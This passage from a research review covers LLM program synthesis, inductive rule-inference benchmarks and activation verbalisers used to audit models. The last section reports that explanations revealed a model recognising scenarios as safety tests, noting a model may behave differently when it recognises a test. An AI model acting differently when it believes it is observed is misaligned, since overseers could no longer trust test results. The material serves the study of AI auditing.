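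Relabelling seems to have contributed less. Pourcel and colleagues sampled 3,000 programs for each training puzzle from the 14-billion-parameter model. It solved 29.3 per cent of the puzzles before fine-tuning and 34.7 per cent after fine-tuning on correct programs alone. Relabelling a mixture of the best and worst attempts raised this to 36.5 per cent, while relabelling a random selection gave only 32.4 per cent.

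A relabelled failure can only contain code that the model could already write, which may partly explain why SOAR's progress slows over successive rounds. SOAR's programs also become less varied, especially for puzzles it has already solved.

Another approach makes the problem smaller and leaves the model unchanged. *LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis* (Khan, Gulwani and colleagues, 2025) does this by reusing parts of failed programs. In one example, the task is to reduce "18 Russell Rd, Edinburgh EH11 3YT" to the street and postcode, but the model's program leaves the city in. The system keeps the program's first step, which splits the address at the commas, and runs it on every example input. It then gives the model the easier problem of writing a program that turns the resulting pieces into the desired output. With this and three similar strategies, the system solved about 30 per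 cent of the hard problems that remained after the model had tried to correct its own mistakes.

### What newer models achieve

Newer models do much better on many of these tasks, but the results depend heavily on the kind of problem. Chan and Cotterell tested their question-asking method on Python functions from *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark in which a model can run a hidden function on inputs of its choice. In the original CodeARC tests, the best of 18 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 52.7 per cent of the problems. With ten starting examples, the six smaller models in Chan and Cotterell's study solved 11 to 30 per cent when they chose their own questions and 18 to 42 per cent with the method, though one of the six did worse with it.

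Scores have risen quickly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles used for SOAR. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 contest scored 24.0 per cent, at about $0.20 per puzzle. By April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 85.0 per cent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The two results are not directly comparable, because the contest used its own hidden puzzles and tight cost limits. Scores depend only on the output grids, so a system can score well without writing a program.

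*PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) tested models on newly generated problems, which no model could have memorised. Each problem gives pairs of strings and asks for the sequence of find-and-replace rules that turns the first string of each pair into the second. The order of the rules matters. Replacing a with b and then b with c turns "ab" into "cc", but the reverse order gives "bc". The design comes from historical linguistics, where scholars reconstruct the order of sound changes in a language.

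On sequences of two to five rules, GPT-5 scored highest, solving 72.4 per cent of the problems in one attempt. Qwen3-32B, an open model, solved 41.9 per cent when it wrote out intermediate steps and 1.8 per cent when it did not. Success fell steadily as sequences grew longer. On the hardest problems, with up to 30 rules, the best models solved fewer than 5 per cent, even when allowed extensive reasoning and repeated attempts.

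The number of rules was the strongest predictor of failure in this test, whereas Li and Ellis found that program length mattered little. The two results may be compatible. Li and Ellis give the example of a program that expands abbreviations of American states, such as NY. A full version is long, but each line is easy to predict from general knowledge. In the harder problems by Naik and colleagues, each rule replaces one to three uppercase or lowercase letters with one to three others. This allows about 20 billion possible rules, although most would search for text that never occurs in the strings. General knowledge does not help predict these rules, so each extra rule makes a program much less probable.

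Naik and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to how the rules interact. The results for GPT-5 only partly support this. Given the correct rules in the wrong order, GPT-5 found a working order 99.7 per cent of the time, so finding the rules seems harder than ordering them for short sequences. But five rules have only 120 possible orders, few enough to try one by one, so this result is weak evidence about longer sequences.

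These benchmarks measure how difficult a problem is, not how far it is from the training data. For most large models, nobody outside the developer knows what the training data contained, so researchers can measure that distance exactly only with a model whose training data they chose themselves.

### A space of programs small enough to map

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt and colleagues listed every program in a very small language and trained models from scratch on chosen parts of it. The programs take one number, x, and apply up to six operations from a list of nine: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. The language has no written constants, but x − x gives 0 and exp(x − x) gives 1. After removing exact duplicates and programs that rarely produce a valid number, the researchers had about 7 million programs.

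They placed every program on two maps, one for behaviour and one for structure. For the behaviour map, they rescaled each program's output curve to the same average and spread, so that only its shape counts, and compressed it to 32 numbers. For the structure map, they divided each program into small overlapping fragments, each containing an operation and its neighbours, counted the fragments, and compressed the counts to 32 numbers. The distance between two programs on either map is the straight-line distance between their points.

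To create a support shift, they found the centre of a map of the programs and the radius that enclosed 80 per cent of them. They trained a model only on programs within that radius, then tested it on new programs from inside and outside it. The model received 1,000 input-output pairs for each test program, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched all of them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

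| Map | Measure | Inside the boundary | Outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | pass@1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Behaviour | pass@10 | 35.9 | 36.6 |
| Structure | pass@1 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Structure | pass@10 | 41.6 | 30.5 |

The models did no worse on unfamiliar behaviour and could match new curves as long as familiar kinds of code produced them. Unfamiliar structure reduced pass@1 by about 30 per cent and pass@10 by about 27 per cent, so extra samples hardly narrowed the relative gap. Ten samples still solved more problems with unfamiliar structure than one sample solved with familiar structure, which fits Li and Ellis's observation that unfamiliar problems are often harder but not impossible.

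The result for behaviour seems to conflict with the formula experiments, in which moving the data points outside the training range ruined recovery. The likely reason is that the network here never received a number outside its training range, however unusual the curve was. In both training and testing, x always lay between −10 and 10, and the network passed every number through tanh, which squeezes all values into the range from −1 to 1. An unfamiliar shape may therefore be harmless as long as the numbers stay within the training range.

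The tanh step may also help explain why all the scores are low. It turns 5 into 0.9999 and 10 into 1.0000, so the network can barely distinguish large values.

The programs inside and outside the boundary are also different test problems, and one group may be harder. A model trained on the outer programs would provide a check. Li and Ellis had such a check for their graphics problems, but Voigt and colleagues don't report one. Without it, some of the 30 per cent loss could reflect harder programs, and there could be a real loss in behaviour despite the equal scores if the outer curves were easier.

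### When each function has only one program

The main experiment kept different programs that compute the same function, such as exp(x) × exp(x) and exp(x + x), so a test program outside the structure boundary could have an equivalent inside it. A model could then answer correctly with a familiar structure, and the measured loss would understate how hard it is to produce new ones.

Voigt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only the shortest program for each function. The loss from unfamiliar structure rose to about 56 per cent, and unfamiliar behaviour again caused no loss. But the scores were very low, with pass@1 falling from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent on the structure map. The best result in the density-shift tests was 2.4 per cent, compared with 30.5 per cent in the main experiment.

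Voigt and colleagues conclude that the alternative versions had greatly helped the models. That is plausible, but the researchers also reduced the training set from 1 million programs to 100,000, which would lower the scores by itself, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

### Training on a more diverse set of programs

To study density shifts, Voigt and colleagues made three training sets of 1 million programs each, all drawn from the same 7 million. They spread the first evenly over the behaviour map and the second evenly over the structure map. For the third, which they call diverse, they sampled evenly from the distinct functions the programs compute. They then tested each model on new programs chosen in each of the three ways. The table gives pass@1 in per cent.

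| Training set | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Even over behaviour | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Even over structure | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

The model trained evenly over behaviour did best on its own kind of test but lost about two thirds of its accuracy on the other two. The diverse model scored about 19 per cent on all three tests, and on the structure test it did slightly better than the model trained for that test.

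A density shift can therefore reduce accuracy at least as much as a support shift, even though nothing in the test lies outside the range of the training data. Comparing models on the same test rules out differences in test difficulty. Training evenly over behaviour gave 9.9 per cent accuracy on the diverse test, about half the 19.3 per cent from diverse training.

These results support training on diverse data as a protection when the test problems are unknown. If future problems are known to resemble the behaviour test, the behaviour model is the better choice, since it scores 30.5 per cent on that test. Across the three tests, the diverse model averages 19.2 per cent and the behaviour model 17.0, so the main benefit of diverse data is consistency.

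The word "diverse" may also be misleading. Voigt and colleagues attribute the result to this training set covering both maps especially well. But their plots show that it is concentrated near the centre of each map, where common programs lie, while the other two sets put more weight on sparse outer regions. The advantage may come partly from having many examples of common programs, rather than from covering as much of the space as possible. SOAR's gains from pooling attempts and from mixing good and bad programs provide some separate support for variety, though in a quite different setting.

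### Nearest neighbours and near misses

A map can be used to measure how far each test problem is from the nearest training program. On the diverse test, where nearly every problem had a training program close by, Voigt and colleagues found practically no difference in this distance between solved and failed problems. When the test set differed from the training set, the problems the model solved were closer to the training data on average than those it failed.

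Voigt and colleagues suggest that the models work by a kind of approximate retrieval, adapting programs they have trained on instead of building answers from basic parts. The distances are consistent with this but don't establish it, because programs in crowded regions of the map may also be simpler, and simple programs could be easier to find for reasons unrelated to retrieval. Retrieval also doesn't easily explain the support test, in which behaviour beyond the training boundary was no harder than behaviour inside it. If retrieval explains the results, closeness in structure must matter more than closeness in behaviour.

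In each set of 1,000 test problems, only 20 to 26 failures came from code that did not parse. Most of the failed programs ran and produced a curve close to the right one, often with a mean squared error between 0.001 and 0.01. A checker that requires an exact match on 1,000 points rejects these programs, but one that has to tolerate noise, as in most scientific work, could accept many of them. Wrong formulas in symbolic regression similarly looked right because they fit the data well.

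In the main experiment, the share of problems solved was about the same for short and long programs. When each function had only one program, longer programs tended to fail more often. These results, together with the contrast between Li and Ellis's findings and those of Naik and colleagues, suggest that length is a poor general measure of difficulty.

### How far the conclusions extend to large models

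Voigt and colleagues draw several conclusions about large language models, but they tested only small networks, with two to eight layers. By a standard estimate, the largest had about 14 million parameters, while the larger model that Li and Ellis fine-tuned had more than 2,000 times as many. The small networks also wrote their programs without any intermediate reasoning.

As Voigt and colleagues increased the size of the networks, each doubling of the computing power used for training added about the same number of percentage points to accuracy, so steady gains required exponentially growing compute. They call this a fundamental bottleneck of the architecture, but the same pattern appeared on familiar problems, so it is not specific to unfamiliar ones. They also measured it only over a narrow range of very small networks, and it may not continue over a range thousands of times larger.

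The gap between familiar and unfamiliar structure is better evidence of a lasting weakness, because it persisted at every size and widened in absolute terms as the networks grew. It could still close in much larger models, or in models that reason before they answer. Voigt and colleagues list the lack of tests on such models among their limitations. In *PBEBench*, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score on a related task from 1.8 to 41.9 per cent.

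They also suggest that large models often score highly on programming benchmarks because their training data is so extensive that almost every test problem closely resembles an example in it. This could well be true of widely published problems, but their experiment cannot confirm it, because it did not measure how close those problems are to any large model's training data. GPT-5 scored 72.4 per cent on newly generated rules, so a large model can do well without having seen the answers. A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because find-and-replace rules are individually familiar and the model failed on most long combinations of them.

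Voigt and colleagues recommend combining language models with evolutionary search, which would supply the unfamiliar structures that the model rarely proposes. Results from other systems suggest that such a search is more likely to find new structures if some of its candidates come from a source other than the model, or if the model learns from what the search finds. TPSR, the guided search for formulas, did badly on unfamiliar data because every candidate it considered depended on its trained model. SOAR's search with the 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle when the model stayed fixed, and retraining the model let it improve further. Voigt and colleagues did not test either kind of system on their arithmetic programs.

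## Over-specific and over-general rules guessed from observations

Some of the formula generators wrote longer formulas when the data points lay outside their training range, as if they were encoding accidental features of the data. Studies of rules stated in words, letters or code only partly support the broader idea that generators make rules too detailed whenever they have to guess them.

A rule is too specific if it covers only some of the cases it should cover, and too general if it covers cases it should not. If the friendly animals in a house are exactly the cats, then "the ragdoll cats are friendly" is too specific and "the animals are friendly" is too general.

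### Simple explanations in invented worlds

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether language models find the simplest explanation for a set of observations. Each problem describes a small world of made-up classes and subclasses, so no model can answer from memory. The problem leaves out some facts about the world and lists observations that follow from them. The model has to supply hypotheses that, together with the remaining facts, explain every observation.

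In one item, David and Brian are sorples and Angela is a gomper. Every sorple is a dropant, and every dropant is a gomper. The item also mentions four categories that don't affect the answer. The observations to explain are that all three people are rainy. The simplest explanation is that every gomper is rainy, since all three are gompers. One model gave this answer but added that every dropant is rainy, which is redundant because every dropant is a gomper.

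Sun and Saparov scored the answers in three ways. Weak accuracy is the share of problems in which the hypotheses explain every observation. Strong accuracy is the share in which they also match the hidden facts exactly. The third score, quality, is

average uses per proposed hypothesis / average uses per true hypothesis,

where a use is one appearance in the proof of an observation. Quality is zero if any observation remains unexplained. In the example, the true hypothesis has three uses, one for each observation. A model that answered "every dropant is rainy" and "Angela is rainy" would use the first hypothesis twice and the second once. The average is 1.5, so the quality is 1.5/3, or 0.5. Simply repeating the three observations as hypotheses would score 1/3. When three annotators chose the best of three answers to each of 100 problems, the highest-quality answer matched their majority choice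 79 per cent of the time.

With a single class and one hidden fact, the models scored above 80 per cent on both kinds of accuracy. In problems with several hidden facts, adding a second level of classes lowered accuracy from above 80 per cent to below 50 per cent for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. Two stronger models, o3 and GPT-5.4, often explained nearly all the observations in worlds with few levels, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the worlds grew deeper. A checker that tested only whether the hypotheses explain the observations would accept many of these inferior answers.

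Sun and Saparov put eight solved demonstrations in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out. Demonstrations from worlds with as many levels as the test problem improved strong accuracy and quality in worlds with three or four levels, while those from single-class worlds with one hidden fact made no significant difference. The simpler demonstrations also contained less information about how to combine hypotheses, so their difference from the test problem may not be the only reason they failed to help.

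To see what went wrong, Sun and Saparov read 200 answers and identified four common errors, then had GPT-4o sort the rest:

- The model adds unnecessary hypotheses, as with the rainy dropants. This was the most common error at every depth.
- It reverses a relation between classes, for example by proposing that all mammals are cats instead of that all cats are mammals.
- It repeats an observation as a hypothesis. One model "explained" the observation that Shirley is a borpin by proposing that Shirley is a borpin.
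- It invents an entity, such as a "dolphant" in a world that has none. Usually the model had picked up the name from a demonstration.

A rule that merely repeats an observation is clearly over-specific, because it explains only that observation. But these results don't show that models rarely over-generalise, because GPT-4o had to assign every mistake to one of the four types, and none of them is over-generalisation.

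The quality score has the same gap. In another item, three individuals are moderate, all three are gergits, and gergits are one kind of dalpist. The hidden fact is that every gergit is moderate. If a model proposed instead that every dalpist is moderate, that single hypothesis would explain the same three observations, and its quality score would not drop. Strong accuracy would count the answer as wrong but would not show whether the rule was too general or too specific.

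Newer models also seem to infer overly specific rules from natural languages. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) compared models with human contestants on linguistics olympiad problems, which require inferring the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. The strongest models reached medal-level scores but tended to miss broad patterns that the human contestants sometimes found. Models also often gave an example sentence where they should have stated a rule.

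### Rewriting rules that are too broad

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for the opposite error. Its problems use rules that change or delete a letter depending on its neighbours. For example, a rule might change c to b whenever ab comes immediately before it, which turns abc into abb but leaves bc unchanged. The model receives pairs of strings, before and after rewriting, and has to give the shortest list of rules that reproduces them. The prompt also gives the alphabet, the type of rule and the window size k, which is the longest stretch of letters that can affect a change.

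For the simplest type of rule, all strings of up to k letters, where k is the window size, are enough to identify the function. With a two-letter alphabet and a window of two, that is six strings. Hua and colleagues always supplied at least this minimal set, so the examples always determined the correct answer.

They classified mistakes by comparing the condition in the proposed rule with the condition in the true one. If the true condition is "after ab", then "after b" is too general, because it drops the first letter and so applies everywhere the true rule does and in other cases too. "After aab" is too specific, because it adds a letter at the front and so applies in fewer cases. If a wrong condition is neither too general nor too specific, the model has missed the rule completely.

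In the three models whose mistakes were analysed, most missing rules had no counterpart among the rules the model proposed. Less often, the model proposed a version that was too general, and rarely one that was too specific. Most of the wrong rules that the models proposed were completely wrong, and more were too general than too specific. The over-specific rules often came in groups. For example, a model might list "after aab", "after bab" and "after cab" instead of combining them into "after ab".

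An over-general rule is easy to catch in this task. The rule "change c to b after b" turns bc into bb, but in the examples bc stays the same, so a checker that runs them will reject the rule. The candidates that pass a weak checker are usually over-specific. The observations about gergits and dalpists are an exception because they include no dalpist that isn't moderate, so a checker has no grounds to reject the broader hypothesis.

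The problems were hard for models of early 2025. With three rules, four letters and a window of four, the minimal set contains 340 strings, and Hua and colleagues supplied twice as many examples. They tested ten functions of each of three types. OpenAI's o3-mini found rules that reproduced all the examples for one function in each of two types and three in the other. The other five models did so for none. Yet o3-mini recovered between 63 and 73 per cent of the individual rules, so many of its answers were partly right.

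The models did worse when given more distinct examples, and at four or five times the minimum number they almost never produced rules that fitted every example. Repeating the minimal examples to lengthen the prompt did much less harm. A longer list is a stricter test, because one mismatch counts as failure, but this cannot explain the drop for the simplest type of rule if the models kept to the window. Any rules of that type that stay within the window and reproduce the minimal set must also reproduce every other example.

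### Ambiguous examples

Outside such controlled tasks, the examples often fit several rules. In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) asked language models to write code that transforms one table into another, working from a single example. GPT-4o's programs correctly transformed 79.7 per cent of the data in new tables, compared with 57.1 per cent for Foofah and 47.3 per cent for Prose, two traditional search systems. But in the tasks that Zhang and Park class as ambiguous, 87 per cent of the test cases failed.

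In one of these tasks, every row contained an item number, a second number and an amount of money. The goal was to collect the amounts into a single row. In the example, the second column happened to run 1, 2, 3, 4, and GPT-4o wrote code that used each of these numbers as the position for the amount. In the test table, the column ran 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, and the program crashed because it tried to write to a position that did not exist.

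The program is over-specific because it relies on an assumption that the example suggested but did not establish. Zhang and Park also let the model revise its code after comparing its output with the example, but this gives no useful feedback when the program already reproduces the example. A second example with a gap in the column would have exposed the error.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found similar accidents in puzzles with coloured grids. They had three models solve the puzzles and state their rules, then judged whether each rule fitted the examples and, if so, whether it used the idea the designers intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that encoded each colour,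 and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the test grid.

Given the grids as numbers, o3 solved 77.1 per cent of the puzzles, while people solved 73.0 per cent. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. The comparison is not quite even, because the human participants saw pictures instead of colour codes and so could not have sorted shapes by code.

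A single test can miss an over-specific rule, so it helps to test each rule many times. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new grid puzzles with three examples and ten tests each. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2 per cent that had ambiguous examples or inconsistent rules. The best model was right on 63.5 per cent of individual tests, but every model passed all ten tests on less than 24 per cent of the puzzles. Some of these failures may come from rules that fit only certain grids, and others from mistakes in applying a correct rule. Accuracy on the output grids alone cannot separate the two.

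### False examples and familiar templates

Examples can also be wrong. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models ten examples of a rule, replaced up to three of them with false ones, and told the models that some might be noisy. The rules included ciphers, operations on lists of numbers, and addition in bases 7, 8 and 9. The models had to write each rule as a Python function, which counted as correct only if it passed ten further tests. When some examples are false, a rule that reproduces all ten is almost certainly over-specific, because it must encode the false ones too.

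False examples did not always lower accuracy. GPT-4o solved 68.3 per cent of the Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter by the same number of places, when all the examples were right, and 75.3 per cent when one in ten was false. On the list problems, its accuracy fell steadily from 39.9 per cent with no false examples to 26.1 per cent with three.

Averages can also hide changes on individual problems. Li and colleagues calculated a consistency score, the share of problems that the model got right both with and without noise or wrong both times. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 Atbash ciphers, which reverse the alphabet so that a becomes z and b becomes y. It solved 65 in each condition, but 15 problems went from right to wrong and another 15 from wrong to right, so the consistency score was 70 per cent. Some of these changes would probably occur even if the model were run twice on the same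 clean examples.

Many mistakes were neither too specific nor too general. The models often mistook Atbash for a Caesar shift, and GPT-4o mistook addition in bases 7 and 9 for addition in base 8 or for ordinary addition plus a constant. This resembles the drift towards a fallback distribution, in which a model produces what was common in training. A checker can catch most such candidates. For example, a Caesar shift that turns a into z, as Atbash does, turns b into a, but Atbash turns b into y.

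Li and colleagues' method has the model propose rules from random subsets of the examples, some of which contain no false examples, then runs each rule on all ten. It keeps the rule that fits the most examples and asks the model to revise it using the ones it doesn't fit. With one false example in ten, GPT-4o reached 51 per cent accuracy on base-8 addition with this method, compared with 18 per cent with the best of the other methods. On base 7 it reached only 5 per cent, so checking helped little where the model rarely proposed the right rule.

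### Separating ambiguity from unfamiliarity

The index program and the misread ciphers are failures with different causes, although in both cases the model settles on a convenient pattern. Ambiguous examples leave several rules open, so even a solver that knew the subject perfectly might choose the wrong one. More informative examples solve this problem. When the data are unfamiliar, the model may fail to find the rule even if the examples determine it completely.

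Adding examples that exclude competing rules, while keeping the correct rule the same, would isolate the effect of ambiguity. A test of unfamiliarity would make the rule or the data less familiar without changing the amount of information. Moving the data points in symbolic regression without changing the formula came close to such a test of unfamiliarity.

*On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes another such test, based on the genetic code. In living cells, each group of three DNA letters, called a codon, stands for an amino acid or marks where a protein ends. The models received examples of DNA sequences with their amino acids and had to translate a new sequence. One version of the test used the natural code, and the other randomly reassigned all codons except those that mark the start and end. The examples always included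 every codon needed for the test sequence, so missing information cannot explain a difference between the versions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 30.6 per cent with the natural code to 11.7 per cent with the random one, and GPT-4.1's fell from 21.2 to 5.7. On the task of writing out the whole codon table, Gemini's score fell from 87.1 to 32.1. That larger drop is harder to interpret, because the examples may not have included every codon, and a model could recall the missing ones from memory only in the natural version.

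Even the translation result reflects more than the effect of unfamiliarity on inference. A model that remembers the natural code does not need to infer anything from the examples, so part of the drop comes from losing that shortcut. The sequences were also hundreds of letters long, and the low scores with the natural code suggest that keeping track of them was hard in itself.

The other studies provide less direct evidence about unfamiliarity:

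| Study | Do the examples determine the rule? | What differs in familiarity? |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and Saparov | Only if one prefers the simplest explanation | The demonstrations |
| Hua and colleagues | Yes | Nothing |
| Zhang and Park | Not in the ambiguous tasks | Nothing |
| Li and colleagues | Usually, though some examples are false | The type of cipher or number base |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes, for translation | The genetic code |

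Hua and colleagues' results rule out ambiguity as the cause of failure, but they do not show that unfamiliarity is the cause, because the problems may simply be hard. Zhang and Park's index program is good evidence of overfitting to an ambiguous example, but it does not show how generators handle unfamiliar data.

### What decides the direction of error

The wording of the task may explain much of the disagreement between the two main studies. Sun and Saparov's sample prompts ask for hypotheses that explain all the observations, which a set containing a redundant hypothesis can still do. Hua and colleagues ask for the shortest list of rules. In their notation a shorter condition is also broader, so a model that shortens its conditions too much will over-generalise. Neither study varied the instruction on the same problems, so this possible cause remains untested.

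The content of the examples matters as well as their number. They reveal a wrong rule only if they include a case that an over-specific rule fails to cover or an exception to an over-general one. Ten more tables with consecutive numbers would not have revealed the mistake in the index program. Models also make poor use of the examples they get. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compared models with an ideal reasoner that updates its beliefs exactly, and found that open models needed far more examples than necessary on the harder tasks. In InductionBench, additional examples even lowered success, which is another reason to hold some back for the checker.

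Scoring proposals for simplicity penalizes redundant hypotheses and long lists of special cases. Training can also encourage simpler answers, to a limited extent. Sun and Saparov fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on their problems, which raised its strong accuracy by 11.0 percentage points in single-class worlds but by only 1.5 in worlds with four levels. Preferring simple rules doesn't prevent over-general ones, because "every gergit is moderate" and "every dalpist is moderate" are equally short.

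## Explanations of a network's internal activations

Like a rule, an explanation can be over-specific, giving more detail than its input supports. Activation verbalisers, which are language models that describe in words what a network's internal activations encode, often make this mistake. An activation is the list of numbers, often several thousand long, that a network computes at one layer for one token. The verbaliser is a generator whose conditioning input is this list and whose candidates are English descriptions.

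Safety researchers want such descriptions because a model's output doesn't always reveal what led to it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic used a verbaliser to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such case, the explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. In other cases, the explanations described a scenario as a safety test although the model's output didn't mention this. This matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

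These explanations have no simple checker, unlike programs, which one can run, or formulas, which one can compare with data. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* points out that nobody knows what an activation really encodes. One can check an explanation's claims about the text the model was processing by looking at that text, but there is no similar reference for claims about what the model plans or suspects, which are the ones auditors need most.

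Some verbalisers, such as LatentQA and Activation Oracles, learn from questions with known answers, so researchers can train them only on cases where the answer can be found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder avoids this limit by learning to write descriptions from which the original activation can be reconstructed.

### Training by reconstruction

The autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a prompt with the activation in place of one token and writes a short explanation. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and produces a list of numbers as long as the activation. After scaling both lists to length 1, the squared distance between them is

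2 × (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between them. The error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 2 for a perpendicular one.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never had an activation as input. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and guess which features a language model would use to predict the next words. They trained the verbaliser to write these guesses from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The main training then repeats three steps:

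1. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a list of numbers, and a smaller error earns a higher reward.
3. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write the explanations with higher rewards, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting point, which helps keep the text readable. The usual measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always predicting the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. This fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparatory stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

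### How false details can earn a reward

None of these steps tests whether a sentence is true. Suppose an activation comes from a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the explanation names a king whom the text never mentions. The name can still reduce the error by moving the reconstructor's output towards activations from Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, the error rose more for true claims than for false ones. Among false claims, it rose more for those related to the text. These differences were noisy, so the error is only a weak test of individual claims.

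The preparatory stage may also teach the verbaliser to make up details, as models do when fine-tuned on facts they don't know. Claude saw the whole snippet when it guessed at features, but the verbaliser has only one activation and may not be able to recover the same details from it. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) replaced Claude's guesses with entirely implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible.

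Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a reconstructor could tell true explanations from false ones. An activation's own explanation gave a closer reconstruction than explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it gave a closer reconstruction than a copy with one altered claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2 per cent of the time in a sample of 35. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from chance. However, the test assumes that the verbaliser's original explanation was true. If the claim was already false before it was altered, both versions were false, and a result near 50 per cent would not be surprising.

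### Measuring confabulation

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on that assumption in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They count a claim as confabulated if the source text contradicts it or doesn't support it. A judge, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reads the text and the explanation, splits the explanation into claims and labels each one. Assertion risk is the share of claims that are confabulated, and confabulated token coverage is the share of the explanation's tokens that these claims occupy. In one example, the text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

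The usefulness test measures how well the judge answers questions from the explanation without seeing the text. The judge classifies properties such as topic and tense on 12 datasets, picks the text's true continuation from ten options, and predicts whether the model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

Lek and colleagues tested four autoencoders released by Anthropic and trained their own for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. For the released autoencoders, assertion risk was between 76 and 93 per cent, yet the judge picked the right continuation at least 96 per cent of the time. An explanation can be mostly false and still informative, for example if it names the wrong king from the right dynasty.

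As reconstruction improved during training, an index of confabulation and poor writing also rose, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because half of the index counts writing defects, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Assertion risk and token coverage rose by at most 11 percentage points on average late in training. Since assertion risk ended at around 80 per cent, most of the confabulation must have been there before reconstruction training began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models, so it is unclear whether reconstruction training makes the problem worse, but it did not solve the problem in either study.

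The judge also does not assess claims about hidden computation, which are the ones auditors care about most. A claim that the text doesn't support could still describe the activation correctly if the model had guessed wrong about the text.

Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence for such claims. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, it planned to end on "rabbit", according to the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. They also found that claims about broad themes were more often true than claims about specific details, and that claims were more often true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens.

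### A reward based on likelihood

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, called Flow-NLA. Ordinary reconstruction rewards an explanation only for improving a single best guess of the activation, so some useful information goes unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the explanation narrows it to right or left. The average of those two directions is zero, as is the average of all four, so the best guess and its expected error stay the same. But the explanation has raised the probability of the actual activation from 1/4 to 1/2. A reward based on the logarithm of this probability rises by ln 2, or about 0.69.

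Real activations are too complicated for the probability to be calculated directly. Flow-NLA instead adds random noise of many strengths to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove it with the help of the explanation. The total error gives a lower bound on the log-probability, apart from a term that is the same for every explanation, and Flow-NLA uses this bound as the reward. The table compares ordinary reconstruction with Flow-NLA, in per cent.

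| Model | Assertion risk | Confabulated token coverage | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 → 71.9 | 68.3 → 54.7 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 → 60.8 | 44.2 → 33.8 | 84.2 → 83.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 → 72.8 | 41.5 → 38.9 | 77.5 → 78.4 |

Assertion risk fell by 9 to 17 points with little loss of usefulness, but most claims were still unsupported. The new reward doesn't compare claims with the text either. The four-directions example explains why it can reward more information, but not why false claims should become rarer. The reward may not account for the whole improvement, because Lek and colleagues also changed how they updated the reconstructor used for scoring, and they acknowledge other differences between the runs.

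### Questions about gist and detail

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) split the task between two models. The first, called an inverter, tries to reproduce the original text from its last token's activation. The second, a language model, then answers questions using only the reproduced text, which researchers can check for mistakes.

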